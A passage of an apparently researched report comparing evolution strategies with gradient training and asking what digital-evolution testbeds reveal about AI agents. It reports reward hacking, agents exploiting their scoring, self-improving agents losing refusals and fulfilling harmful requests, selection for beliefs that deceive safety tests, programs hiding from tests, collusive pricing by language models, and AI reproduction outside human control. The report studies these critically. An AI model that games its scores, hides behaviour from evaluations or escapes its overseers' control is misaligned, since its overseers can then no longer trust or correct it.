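Since 2025, researchers have been able to compare the two methods on the same language model with the same score. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to fine-tune a model on a score. In the variant called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question. Gradient training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. GRPO compares different answers from the same weights, whereas an evolution strategy varies the weights.

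Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion weights on Countdown, a task that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Their evolution strategy used only 30 trial models per update, whereas earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. It raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 21.4 for GRPO.

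Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, then used the same evolution code with a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight comparisons. Two of the models appear in both studies, with these accuracies on Countdown:

| Model | Evolution, Qiu | GRPO, Qiu | Evolution, Abdi | GRPO, Abdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
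| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8% | 13.0% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The GRPO results differ by 42 and 25 points between the studies, much more than the evolution results do. Part of this gap may come from how each team measured accuracy, since Abdi and colleagues report the peak on validation questions. But most of it seems to come from how well each team got GRPO to work. Abdi and colleagues also write that evolution stays within three or four points of GRPO for both models, but their figure for Llama on Countdown contradicts this.

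They found a larger difference in how much of their existing ability the models lost. As the evolution strategy trained the Qwen model on Countdown, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell to about 10% below its best, and it kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 updates, the evolved model's weights had moved about a thousand times as far from their starting values as the GRPO model's had. This is roughly what one would expect if most of each evolution-strategy update is noise.

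Ba and colleagues dispute that moving the weights so far must cause forgetting. When they kept only the larger weight changes from an evolution run, the gains on the task remained, so most of the movement had little effect. The model also kept its other abilities under suitable settings. Ba and colleagues attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues found to overfitting, since that study trained on only 200 examples per task. Forgetting therefore looks like a risk of evolution strategies under some settings rather than an unavoidable result of their noisy updates.

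### Which method keeps rare answers?

The methods differ most clearly on answers that a model gives only occasionally. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a question is correct. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5%. Its average accuracy is 17.5%, but with 32 attempts it almost always solves the first and has an 81% chance of solving the second, so its average pass@32 is about 90%. If training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy more than doubles to 40%, but pass@32 falls to 50%.

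GRPO often has this effect. In the easier of two settings that Ba and colleagues tested, models fine-tuned with GRPO scored below the original model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. With equal computation, GRPO improved single-answer accuracy more on average than the evolution strategy did, but the evolution strategy was better on average with 16 or 32 attempts.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On one set of maths problems, evolution usually matched reinforcement learning at just two attempts and outperformed it with more. Hayes and colleagues work at the same laboratory as Qiu, but Ba and colleagues do not, so this difference has support from a separate team.

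The search method therefore matters here even though the model, task and score are the same. An evolved model used as a stand-in for one trained by reinforcement learning might show rare behaviours that the reinforcement-trained model has lost. However, these experiments measured correct answers to maths and science questions, and nobody has shown that rare ways of coordinating follow the same pattern.

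### The claim of less reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking. To test this, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct answer. For example, if the shortest correct answer to "Name one primary color" is "Red", any three characters earn the full reward, while "Blue" loses a point for its extra letter.

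GRPO sometimes exploited this loophole by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. This happened when the penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour was small or absent, and a larger penalty stopped it. The evolution strategy scored about as well and produced no nonsense, even without such a penalty.

Qiu and colleagues ran each listed setting four times. Two settings used evolution, and none of their eight runs showed hacking. By the formula for null results, hacking could still occur in up to 31% of such runs. The experiment also covered only one model and one very crude reward. Hacking here meant visible nonsense, so a subtler exploit could have escaped notice. Qiu and colleagues also measured how far each model's outputs had drifted from the original model's. Models trained with evolution generally drifted less for a similar reward. This is useful evidence that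 the model kept its old behaviour, but it does not measure whether the answers were right.

They suggest that evolution has trouble keeping a hacked solution because its neighbours in weight space score badly, but they did not measure this. Another of their explanations seems at least as likely. During GRPO training, the model picks words at random as it writes, so it will sometimes try an odd symbol, and if the symbol raises the reward, training makes it more common. The evolved models always chose their most probable word. A small change to the weights of a model that writes fluent English rarely makes nonsense its most probable output, so evolution may hardly ever have found the loophole.

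Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that every optimization method can exploit an error in the score if it can reach the behaviour the error rewards. The paper presents a framework and no new experiments on language models, but the point fits the evidence. In one case it describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at finding defects did not improve.

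No independent team appears to have replicated the claim that evolution is less prone to reward hacking than gradient training. Abdi and colleagues compared only accuracy and forgetting. Lehman writes that nearly everyone who works with evolution has seen a sensible fitness function reward the wrong thing, so evolution in general does not have this advantage. At most, the claim applies to small changes to a model that already behaves sensibly.

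### Agents that compete while learning by gradients

The fine-tuning experiments trained one model at a time. Petri Dish NCA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies gradient training to several agents that compete for territory on one grid. Each agent is a neural cellular automaton (NCA), a cellular automaton whose rule is a small neural network. At each cell, the agents output lists of numbers for attack and defence, and the match between one agent's attack and another's defence determines each agent's share of the cell. Every few steps, gradient training adjusts each agent's network to hold more territory. The objective resembles survival in Tierra, but here each agent learns during its life instead of depending on a useful mutation.

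In *Digital Ecosystems*, Darlow built an interactive version with five networks. He saved one state of the world and continued from it with three common ways of applying gradients, changing only the training method. Under plain gradient descent, all five networks settled into stable territories. With momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, they took turns dominating, and at a high learning rate one network was permanently shut out. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, produced waves at a low learning rate. At a high rate, one network briefly took about three quarters of the grid before collapsing.

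Even two forms of gradient training can therefore lead interacting agents to different outcomes from the same starting point. Darlow's explanation is that a network trained with momentum keeps adapting to a rival that has already lost its lead, which lets a third network overtake both. His results come from single runs, with learning rates he chose to make the differences visible. The software also doesn't repeat a run exactly. Two continuations under identical settings differed in who owned 26% of the cells after 94 steps, mostly at the borders. This variation is enough to affect who wins, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between stable territories and repeated takeovers.

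Darlow also saw pairs of networks share territory in fine checkerboard patterns, which he calls cooperation. The objective in his version rewarded balanced populations and gave extra weight to the smallest, which in effect gave the networks a shared score. He did not specify the checkerboards, but they serve that objective. Shared scores also favoured behaviour that helped others in the signalling experiments.

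*Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) combines evolution and gradient training in a system called PBT-NCA. The system runs a population of Petri Dish worlds, 30 in one experiment, and the networks inside each world learn by gradients. An outer evolutionary loop scores the worlds by how much they differ from earlier worlds and from each other. It then replaces the lowest-scoring worlds with altered copies of the best ones, which include everything their networks have learned so far. Without this loop, the worlds often froze, turned into noise, or were taken over by a single network.

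Berdica and colleagues saw coordinated waves, clusters that broke off to colonise distant areas, and trails of cells that moved like ants. No objective explicitly rewarded cooperation. But the outer loop selected worlds that looked unusual, which partly explains the striking patterns. They are therefore weak evidence of how often gradient-trained agents coordinate without a search for novelty. A moving pattern also doesn't prove that one network depends on another. Testing that would require an intervention, such as blocking one network's outputs.

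### Is evolution a misleading analogy?

People who worry about AI often point to human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people use contraception, so a training process can produce minds with goals other than the one it selected for. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected to this use of evolution in a 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the training that kept it well behaved.)

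Pope's main argument is that evolution shaped human behaviour only indirectly. It selected genomes, genomes specify a brain that can learn, and the brain learns most of its behaviour during a lifetime. A generation of thirty years lasts about a billion seconds, so a brain that adjusted itself once a second would change about a billion times for each chance selection gets to alter the genome. Gradient training directly adjusts the weights that produce a model's behaviour. Pope therefore considers a person's learning within a lifetime a better comparison for AI training than evolution, and thinks we can learn little about AI training from the gap between human goals and reproductive success.

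This is a good objection to arguments that rely on human evolution, but it has much less force against most of the testbeds described here, because they have no such middle layer. Density-classification rules, Tierra programs and the signalling robots do not learn. Their genome is the rule for behaviour, as the weights are in a trained network. For networks that evolve by small mutations on a fixed task, the correspondence that Whitelam and colleagues proved is a direct reply to the objection.

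The objection does apply to the networks that had to learn which objects were food, because their genomes shaped how they learned. It also applies to PBT-NCA, whose outer loop selects worlds while the networks inside them keep learning, and to Ecoffet and colleagues' example of human hunger.

Direct training still judges a system by its outputs, and different internal aims can produce the same outputs during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes this argument and treats both gradient descent and evolution as processes that could produce a system with its own objective. The argument shows that this objective could differ from the one used in training, but not that it is likely to.

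The other reply is that AI agents are acquiring a middle layer of their own. An agent that keeps notes, reads other agents' messages and changes its approach over a long task learns after training has ended. Training then relates to that later behaviour roughly as a genome relates to an organism's behaviour over its lifetime. How close the parallel is depends on how much of this later learning the training already includes. If developers train an agent on whole tasks, including the note-taking, gradients shape how it uses its notes.

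In worlds like Tierra and the Z80 soups, nobody wrote an objective, and programs persist by copying themselves. Developers, by contrast, normally choose the objective for a learned agent. Parasites in Tierra are evidence of what selection by survival can produce, so they are relevant to learned agents mainly where some process determines which agents persist and spread.

### What pretraining adds

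Apart from any difference in how they search, evolution and gradient training usually start from different places. The evolved agents in this report began as random rules, random weights or simple hand-written programs that copied themselves. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human text before anyone fine-tunes it.

The signalling robots needed many generations to connect a blue light with food, and separate populations settled on opposite meanings. Two agents built on language models share a vocabulary from the start, and they were trained on text about teamwork, price-fixing and cheating in exams. They may coordinate without any selection if their situation resembles something in that text. So if a behaviour takes 500 generations to evolve, or never evolves, that is weak evidence about how quickly language-model agents would show it. The training text can also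 make agents more cooperative or cautious than evolved ones, since it contains rules and reasons for following them.

The fine-tuning results depend heavily on the starting model. With the same settings, the evolution strategy of Qiu and colleagues brought a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights to 14.4% on Countdown and one with 7 billion to 66.8%. Larger models differ in more than their pretraining, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. But Hayes and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, some original models overtook the versions fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. This suggests that much of the fine-tuning changed how often the models gave existing answers instead of creating new ones.

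An experimenter could separate the effect of pretraining from that of the search method by training agents in the same world, with the same score, using either evolution or gradient training on networks with and without pretraining. None of the experiments described here does this for coordination.

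## Evolution in which a language model writes the changes

A trained language model can also write each change to the programs being evolved. As in the earlier testbeds, the computer keeps a population of programs and selects among them. The model's weights usually stay fixed, whereas an evolution strategy changes them. *Evolution through Large Models*, by Lehman and others, was an early example. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places that paper in a line of work that now includes agents able to edit their own improvement procedure.

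### The mutation loop

Systems of this kind differ in detail, but most follow these steps.

1. The computer stores a collection of programs with their scores.
2. It picks a parent, usually favouring programs that score well or behave unusually.
3. It sends the parent's code to a language model, with a description of the environment and an instruction to improve the program. Some systems also send the parent's test results.
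4. The model writes a changed version.
5. The computer checks that the new program runs. If it doesn't, the computer discards it or asks the model again.
6. It scores the new program, decides whether to keep it, and returns to step 2.

Using a language model to write the changes alters what evolution can produce, even though the rest of the process stays the same. Random edits to ordinary program code often produce code that doesn't run. A language model usually writes working code, and it can make several changes at once that are useful only together. The robots that signalled at the poison never switched to signalling at the food, because changing either the signal or the response alone was harmful. If their controllers had been short, readable programs, a language model could have rewritten both in one edit.

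A language model may also miss changes that random mutation finds. Tierra's first parasites arose when a flipped bit made a program miscalculate its own length. A model asked to improve the program would be unlikely to make that mistake, though it might write a parasite deliberately because its training data describes them.

The model's biases also affect every variant it writes. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, point out that these biases and selection can reinforce each other and narrow the population, particularly when the model sees only the best programs so far. This weakens null results, because a hundred runs with the same model all tend to miss the changes that model rarely writes. The 3% bound for 100 clean runs therefore applies only to evolution with that model and prompt.

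### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used this loop to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a ring of 8,000 memory cells and try to make each other crash. Each cell holds one instruction, and any program can overwrite any cell. The instruction types, modifiers, addressing modes and addresses listed in the paper combine to give about 460 billion possible instructions for each cell. Many of them work equally well, but replacing an instruction at random would still rarely produce a particular useful one.

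A run starts with one program written by a person. In the first round, the system evolves a program to beat it. In each later round, the system evolves a program to beat the original and all earlier winners. Earlier winners never change. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

In a battle of $N$ programs lasting $\mathcal{T}$ steps, the programs still alive at each step share $N/\mathcal{T}$ points equally. If one of two programs dies halfway through, it earns 0.5 points and the survivor earns 1.5. The total is always $N$, so a program can gain only at others' expense. This makes the set-up suitable for studying attack and defence but poorly suited to looking for cooperation.

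GPT-4.1 mini wrote all the changes. It received the parent program and a manual for the game's language, but not the results of the parent's battles. Within a round, the system sorted programs by how much memory they touched and how many parallel threads they started, and kept the best program in each category. The search did worse when the system kept only the single best program overall.

The first experiment ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written programs. Almost every human program (96.3%) lost to or tied with at least one evolved program, but the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the human programs. Each had specialised in beating the opponent it had evolved against, much as block expansion had relied on one ring size.

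Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting programs. They measured a program's generality as the share of 317 human-written programs that it beat or tied in one-on-one battles. Generality rose over the rounds, and one evolved program reached 84.5%. When each program played against as many as ten earlier winners instead of only the latest, there were 77% fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

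Programs from independent runs became more alike in behaviour, but their code stayed as different as before. The researchers compared behaviour using each program's scores against all 317 opponents, and compared code using a model that converts text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. The convergence in behaviour is weak. It is visible only across many runs, and the fitted trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

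Core War may favour one general strategy, or GPT-4.1 mini may tend to write one. The code stayed varied, which is some evidence against the second explanation, but a model can write the same strategy in many ways. Repeating the 96 runs with another model, or with random mutation, would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Kumar and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

Because the programs converged in behaviour but not in code, a tester who searches for known pieces of code could miss a strategy that keeps reappearing. A simple statistical model could still predict 46% of the variation in generality from the source text alone. Kumar and colleagues warn that the comments in the evolved programs, which the language model also wrote, may be wrong. They also had to patch the simulator because some of the programs exploited faults in it, for example by producing extremely large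 numbers.

### Evolving the goals

Bolouri and colleagues, who developed Habitats at Google DeepMind, evolve what agents are trained to do. Each genome is a reward function, a short program that scores an agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning then trains a controller to score well on it. The agents either play at a card table with no set game or control one of three simulated bodies, such as a running "cheetah".

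The system tests every controller on every reward function in the population. A reward function survives only if its own controller scores highest on it and beats random behaviour. If controller A scores 8 on its own reward function but controller B, trained for something else, scores 9 on it, the system removes A and its reward function. In one run, a controller trained on arithmetic patterns in the cards displaced several specialist controllers this way, and the population narrowed before new goals appeared.

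Two separately prompted language models write the new reward functions. The Planner reads the whole table of scores, picks parents and describes a behaviour to try next. The Mutator turns the description into code. In one case the Planner described a coordinated backward gallop, and the cheetah trained with the resulting reward function learned to run backwards.

The researchers measured diversity by how differently the controllers scored across the reward functions. Diversity in the final populations averaged 0.38 with the Planner and 0.22 without it, but these figures are not directly comparable because each method was scored on its own reward functions. A test on ten card tasks chosen in advance provides better evidence. After 10,000 practice episodes, a new controller that could call on 15 evolved ones won 62% of its comparisons with controllers trained from scratch, versus 53% when the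 15 came from runs without the Planner. Each method had only three runs.

The choice of language model made an even larger difference. On the card table, diversity with Gemini 4 Argon was 62% higher than with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 110% higher than with Gemini 3.8 Flash, although all three models produced goals that controllers could learn. Testers looking for rare behaviour should therefore use several models as well as more runs.

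The controllers never meet, so Habitats does not study coordination. Bolouri and colleagues kept their experiments in simulation. They warn that outside simulation, automatically generated goals could be unintended or exploit flaws in evaluation, and they recommend human approval before deployment.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In the systems above, the language model and the instructions for using it stay the same throughout a run. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the part that makes the changes evolve too. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

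The agents' genome is the Python code around a fixed language model, including their tools and their procedure for solving a task. The system keeps an archive of agents and picks parents by their scores on coding tests, favoring those with few children. The researchers chose coding tests because a better programmer should also be better at reprogramming itself. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores below its parent.

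After evolution had produced 80 new agents, the best one solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during evolution, so part of its apparent gain did not carry over to the full benchmark.

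Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes, and it also suffered when the system kept only the latest agent. At two points in the SWE-bench run, an ancestor of the agent that eventually scored highest did worse than its parent, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded it.

The evolved agent still outperformed the first one when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used during evolution, scoring 59.5% against 19%. Useful changes included adding finer editing tools and making several attempts at a task before asking a model to choose the best.

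Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change, and found no evidence of malicious behaviour. In a separate experiment, however, a variant of the system exploited the way it was scored instead of solving the intended problem.

Later systems change other parts of the process. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by its descendants, while Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools during a task. Changes made during a task are harder to test in advance, because the agent that finishes the task may differ from the one that began it.

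### What agents lose as they improve

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens to safety when agents change themselves. They distinguish changes to the model's weights, its memory, its tools, and the workflow that organises its steps. Most of their agents accumulate changes individually, with no population or competition between copies, so the paper uses "evolution" in a broader sense than digital evolution. The workflow experiment is closest to digital evolution because it searches among many versions and keeps the one that scores best on coding.

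In the memory experiment, a coding agent condensed its past work into written strategies. In the workflow experiment, the search ran for 20 iterations. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents for harmful code.

| | Before | After | After, with a cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
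| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The winning workflow looked harmless. It made three attempts and combined them, favouring detailed answers. A simple calculation shows how this could remove most refusals. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, the attempts are independent, and the final step prefers any answer to a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts do:

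$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048.$$

That is 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. The attempts probably weren't independent, because the model ran with little randomness, so other changes may have contributed. Either way, the coding score gave no credit for refusing, and nothing in the search protected refusals. The Darwin Gödel Machine also evolved repeated attempts with a final choice, so its agents are worth checking for the same loss of refusals.

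Memory can change an agent abruptly. In one simulated service job, an agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and it gave unsafe answers far more often. In a larger test with seven models, leading models chose, in more than 60% of cases, actions that had earned praise before but harmed the user or the company, and they never did so without memories. The researchers wrote those memories, so the test shows that misleading experience can cause this behaviour, but not how often agents acquire such experience.

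In the test of the tool route, agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. They acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The paper's introduction gives 76%, which is the rate for the worst of eight models. Neither figure isolates the effect of reuse, because models might write equally insecure code without reusing anything. When agents imported public software that the researchers had injected with malicious code, the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised this to 69%.

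Changes to the weights also reduced safety. Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

### Selection among deployed agents

A company could start to breed agents without intending to. Suppose it runs many support agents, each with its own notes, and every week replaces the worst-rated ones with altered copies of the best-rated. At first, 1% of the agents grant every refund request, and good ratings earn them 10% more copies per week than the others. The odds of finding this habit in a randomly chosen agent start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each week. It will be present in half the agents after

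$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.1} \approx 48$$

weeks, although nobody chose it.

Selection could also favor a habit of looking safe. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates populations of imaginary models, each holding a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value and a separate effect on the model's safety test score. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but has negative true value. Models with higher scores leave more copies. The share of beliefs that are deceptive rises from 25% to about 35% over the simulation when effects on the score are unrelated to true value, and is zero when the two match perfectly.

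In another version of the simulation, beliefs come from three groups. When the "deceptive" group supplies 10% of them, 31.8% of the final beliefs count as deceptive. The two percentages are not comparable, because the final count also includes beliefs from the other groups that happen to have a negative value. The simulation contains no language models, but it supports the general point that selection on an imperfect test can preserve what the test misses.

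Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition would expose AI agents to natural selection, which tends to favour selfish traits, meaning those that help a system spread at the expense of others. Müller and colleagues make a related argument about evolvable AI, in which components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can all evolve. In a passage quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they suggest that AI complex enough to evolve further complexity may be a more critical milestone than human-level AI. They want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete, centralised human control.

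The main objection is that people direct this selection. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Simon Friederich, compares AI development to domestication. Developers choose which systems to copy, and can choose obedient ones even in a highly competitive market, much as breeders made dogs less aggressive towards people by not letting aggressive dogs reproduce. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely such reproduction is and how soon it could happen.

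Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses control over reproduction as the test for domestication. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Deployed agents could also be partly domesticated, for example if a person approves each new type of agent but software sets the number of copies to run.

Domestication requires control over reproduction, but that control may not be enough. Ofria had it in Avida, and his programs still evolved to hide their speed from his test. A dog breeder can usually see aggression, but a company that selects agents by customer ratings may not see how the agents earned those ratings, so it could breed an unwanted habit even with complete control over reproduction.

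Better records would help settle the dispute. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines the whole system around a model, not just the model. A company could record each agent's parent, what changed, and who approved the copy. If agents keep spreading after the company has withdrawn them, the company no longer controls selection. If all copying is authorised but habits nobody chose keep becoming more common, people control reproduction but not which habits it favours. If neither happens over many rounds of copying, that is evidence for the domestication view, at least under those conditions.

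### Why testbeds would become closer models

If companies copy, alter and keep agents according to their success, selection helps shape behaviour in both deployed agents and evolved testbeds. It then matters less how closely a digital organism resembles a language model. A tester could draw on the earlier experiments to check whether agents gain from hiding something during a test, whether they share a score, and how quickly an advantage leads to more copies.

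The time a behaviour takes to evolve through random mutation would still be a poor guide, so a useful testbed would let a language model write the changes while many agents share an environment and keep adapting to each other. None of the four studies above combines these features. Digital Red Queen comes closest, but its earlier winners no longer change, so a host could never evolve a defence against a new parasite. As a next step, Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many programs evolve together.

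## From closed worlds to open environments

Engineers who evolve circuits and robot controllers have long known that a solution can stop working when they move it to a new setting. These cases are simpler than any involving language-model agents, and in some of them the experimenter measured how much performance fell after the move.

### A circuit that used its surroundings

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, ran evolution on a real chip instead of in a simulator. Each genome was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's grid of reconfigurable cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, and each cell reacted in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts about 200,000 times longer. Many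 people thought the task was impossible. By about generation 4,100, Thompson could see no errors in the best circuit's output.

He then froze cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 of the 100 did. A few of these had no wired path to the output. Freezing one of them badly damaged the circuit, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, which a normal circuit diagram would not show.

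In the 1996 paper, the circuit was less fragile than its reputation for working only on one chip and at one temperature suggests. During evolution the chip stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. At 43.0 °C and 23.5 °C, its output for one of the tones flickered a small fraction of the time. Thompson also moved the final population to another corner of the same chip, though he did not try a second chip in that paper. In the new corner, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

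Evolution had used real silicon throughout, so no simulator was at fault. The circuit relied on whatever had stayed constant around it, including physical effects that nobody had listed. The population also adapted to the move much better than its best member did, so testing only the top-scoring agent in a new setting may make the evolved behaviour seem to transfer worse than it does. Thompson planned to score each future circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. He was not certain this would work, because no set of chips covers every combination of conditions.

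### Learning where to trust a simulator

Most robot controllers evolve in simulation, because a real robot is too slow for thousands of trials. Controllers that do well in simulation often do badly on the physical machine, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux suspected that the best simulated controllers tend to exploit whatever the simulator models badly, as Sims's twitching swimmers did. If so, selecting more strongly for simulated performance widens the gap.

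Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) call their remedy the transferability approach in *Crossing the Reality Gap*. It leaves the simulator unchanged and makes the search account for the simulator's limits. The robot runs a few controllers, and the computer records how much each one's real behaviour differs from its simulated behaviour. A statistical model then predicts that difference for untested controllers. Evolution selects for both a high simulated score and a small predicted difference, and it chooses new controllers for real trials partly because they behave differently from those already tested.

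Suppose one gait covers 150 cm in simulation but only 40 cm on the real robot, while another covers 110 cm in simulation and 100 cm on the robot. Ordinary selection would favour the first gait because it goes further in simulation. The transferability approach uses the first gait's 110 cm shortfall to predict that similar gaits will also transfer poorly, so the search moves towards gaits like the second. In the full study, *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Koos and colleagues tested this on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk. For each, about ten trials on the physical robot were enough to find controllers that worked well in reality.

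A tester of AI agents could divide a budget in the same way, with many cheap runs in a testbed and a few expensive ones in a realistic setting. But the method needs a quantity that means the same thing in both places, as walking distance does. For coordination, the nearest equivalent might be how often one agent's message changes another agent's next action. Each trial would also need a whole group of agents, and ten trials would provide little evidence about behaviour unlike any observed in them.

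### Prices that rise together

Pricing software is unusual in that economists have studied the same kind of coordination in simulation, with language models and in a real market.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simulated sellers set prices by Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with its current estimate of the long-run profit from each action in each situation. In the basic version, two sellers choose among 15 prices and remember only the last pair of prices. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 table entries per seller. The sellers cannot communicate, and nothing in their programming mentions cooperation. The researchers measured the result by

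$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi_N$ the profit under competition and $\pi_M$ the profit if the sellers acted as a single monopolist. If competition yields 100 and monopoly 150, a profit of 140 gives $\Delta = 0.8$. Two sellers typically reached between 70% and 90%. In the standard set-up the figure was 85%, falling to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

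High prices alone would not show that the sellers coordinated, because two programs that learned badly in the same way could both end up charging too much. So Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices. This showed that one seller's price depended on the other's. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) found in *Collusion by Mistake* that Q-learners price more competitively if they explore more thoroughly during training, so some of the excess profit may come from learning that stopped too early. That finding is compatible with the response to the price cut, but it suggests that the size of the dependence is partly an accident of the training schedule.

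Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put sellers built on GPT-4 into a similar market for 300 rounds per run. Q-learners need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, but the language-model sellers charged more than the competitive price within 300. They charged more when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it pointed out that lower prices increase sales. Neither prompt asked for collusion. The sellers' written plans mentioned concerns about starting a price war, an idea that a Q-learner's table cannot represent but a language model could have learned from its training text.

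The field study comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) had no record of which stations used it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing, such as how often it changed prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. In their working paper, adoption raised margins by 9% on average, but only at stations that had competitors. Where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did.

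These comparisons rule out several shared causes. A rise in the price of oil would also have affected stations without the software. If the programs were just better at predicting demand, stations with no competitor and lone adopters in two-station markets should also have gained from them. The comparisons don't show whether two separate programs learned to respond to each other or one supplier had sold both stations software with similar rules. Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits learning better than a built-in rule. The finding also depends on an inference about which stations had adopted the software.

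The effect had the same direction in the market as in simulation, but its size can't be compared directly because a 28% rise in margins and a $\Delta$ of 85% measure different things. The speed did not carry over to language models at all.

### Agreeing on a name

In a naming game, two players each pick a name without seeing the other's choice, and both score if the names match. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of language-model agents play this game in random pairs. A typical group had 24 agents choosing from ten letters. Whole groups settled on one letter, even though each agent saw only its own last few rounds and did not know that it belonged to a group.

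Copies of one model could also agree without influencing each other, because they share the same training. If each copy picks the letter A 80% of the time on its first move, two copies that have never interacted will match at least 64% of the time. Ashery and colleagues therefore measured what the agents chose before they had any history. For some sets of letters, the agents had no initial preference, yet groups still converged, and they converged on some letters more often than on others. This bias appears only when agents interact, so testing one agent at a time would miss it.

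The researchers then added a minority of agents that always used a different letter. A large enough minority overturned the convention, but the size required varied greatly between models. A language-model agent can change its choice as soon as its recent history changes, whereas the signalling robots needed mutations to change theirs. Conventions in language-model groups may therefore form quickly and be easier to replace by a few agents that never change their choice.

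### Recognising an evaluation

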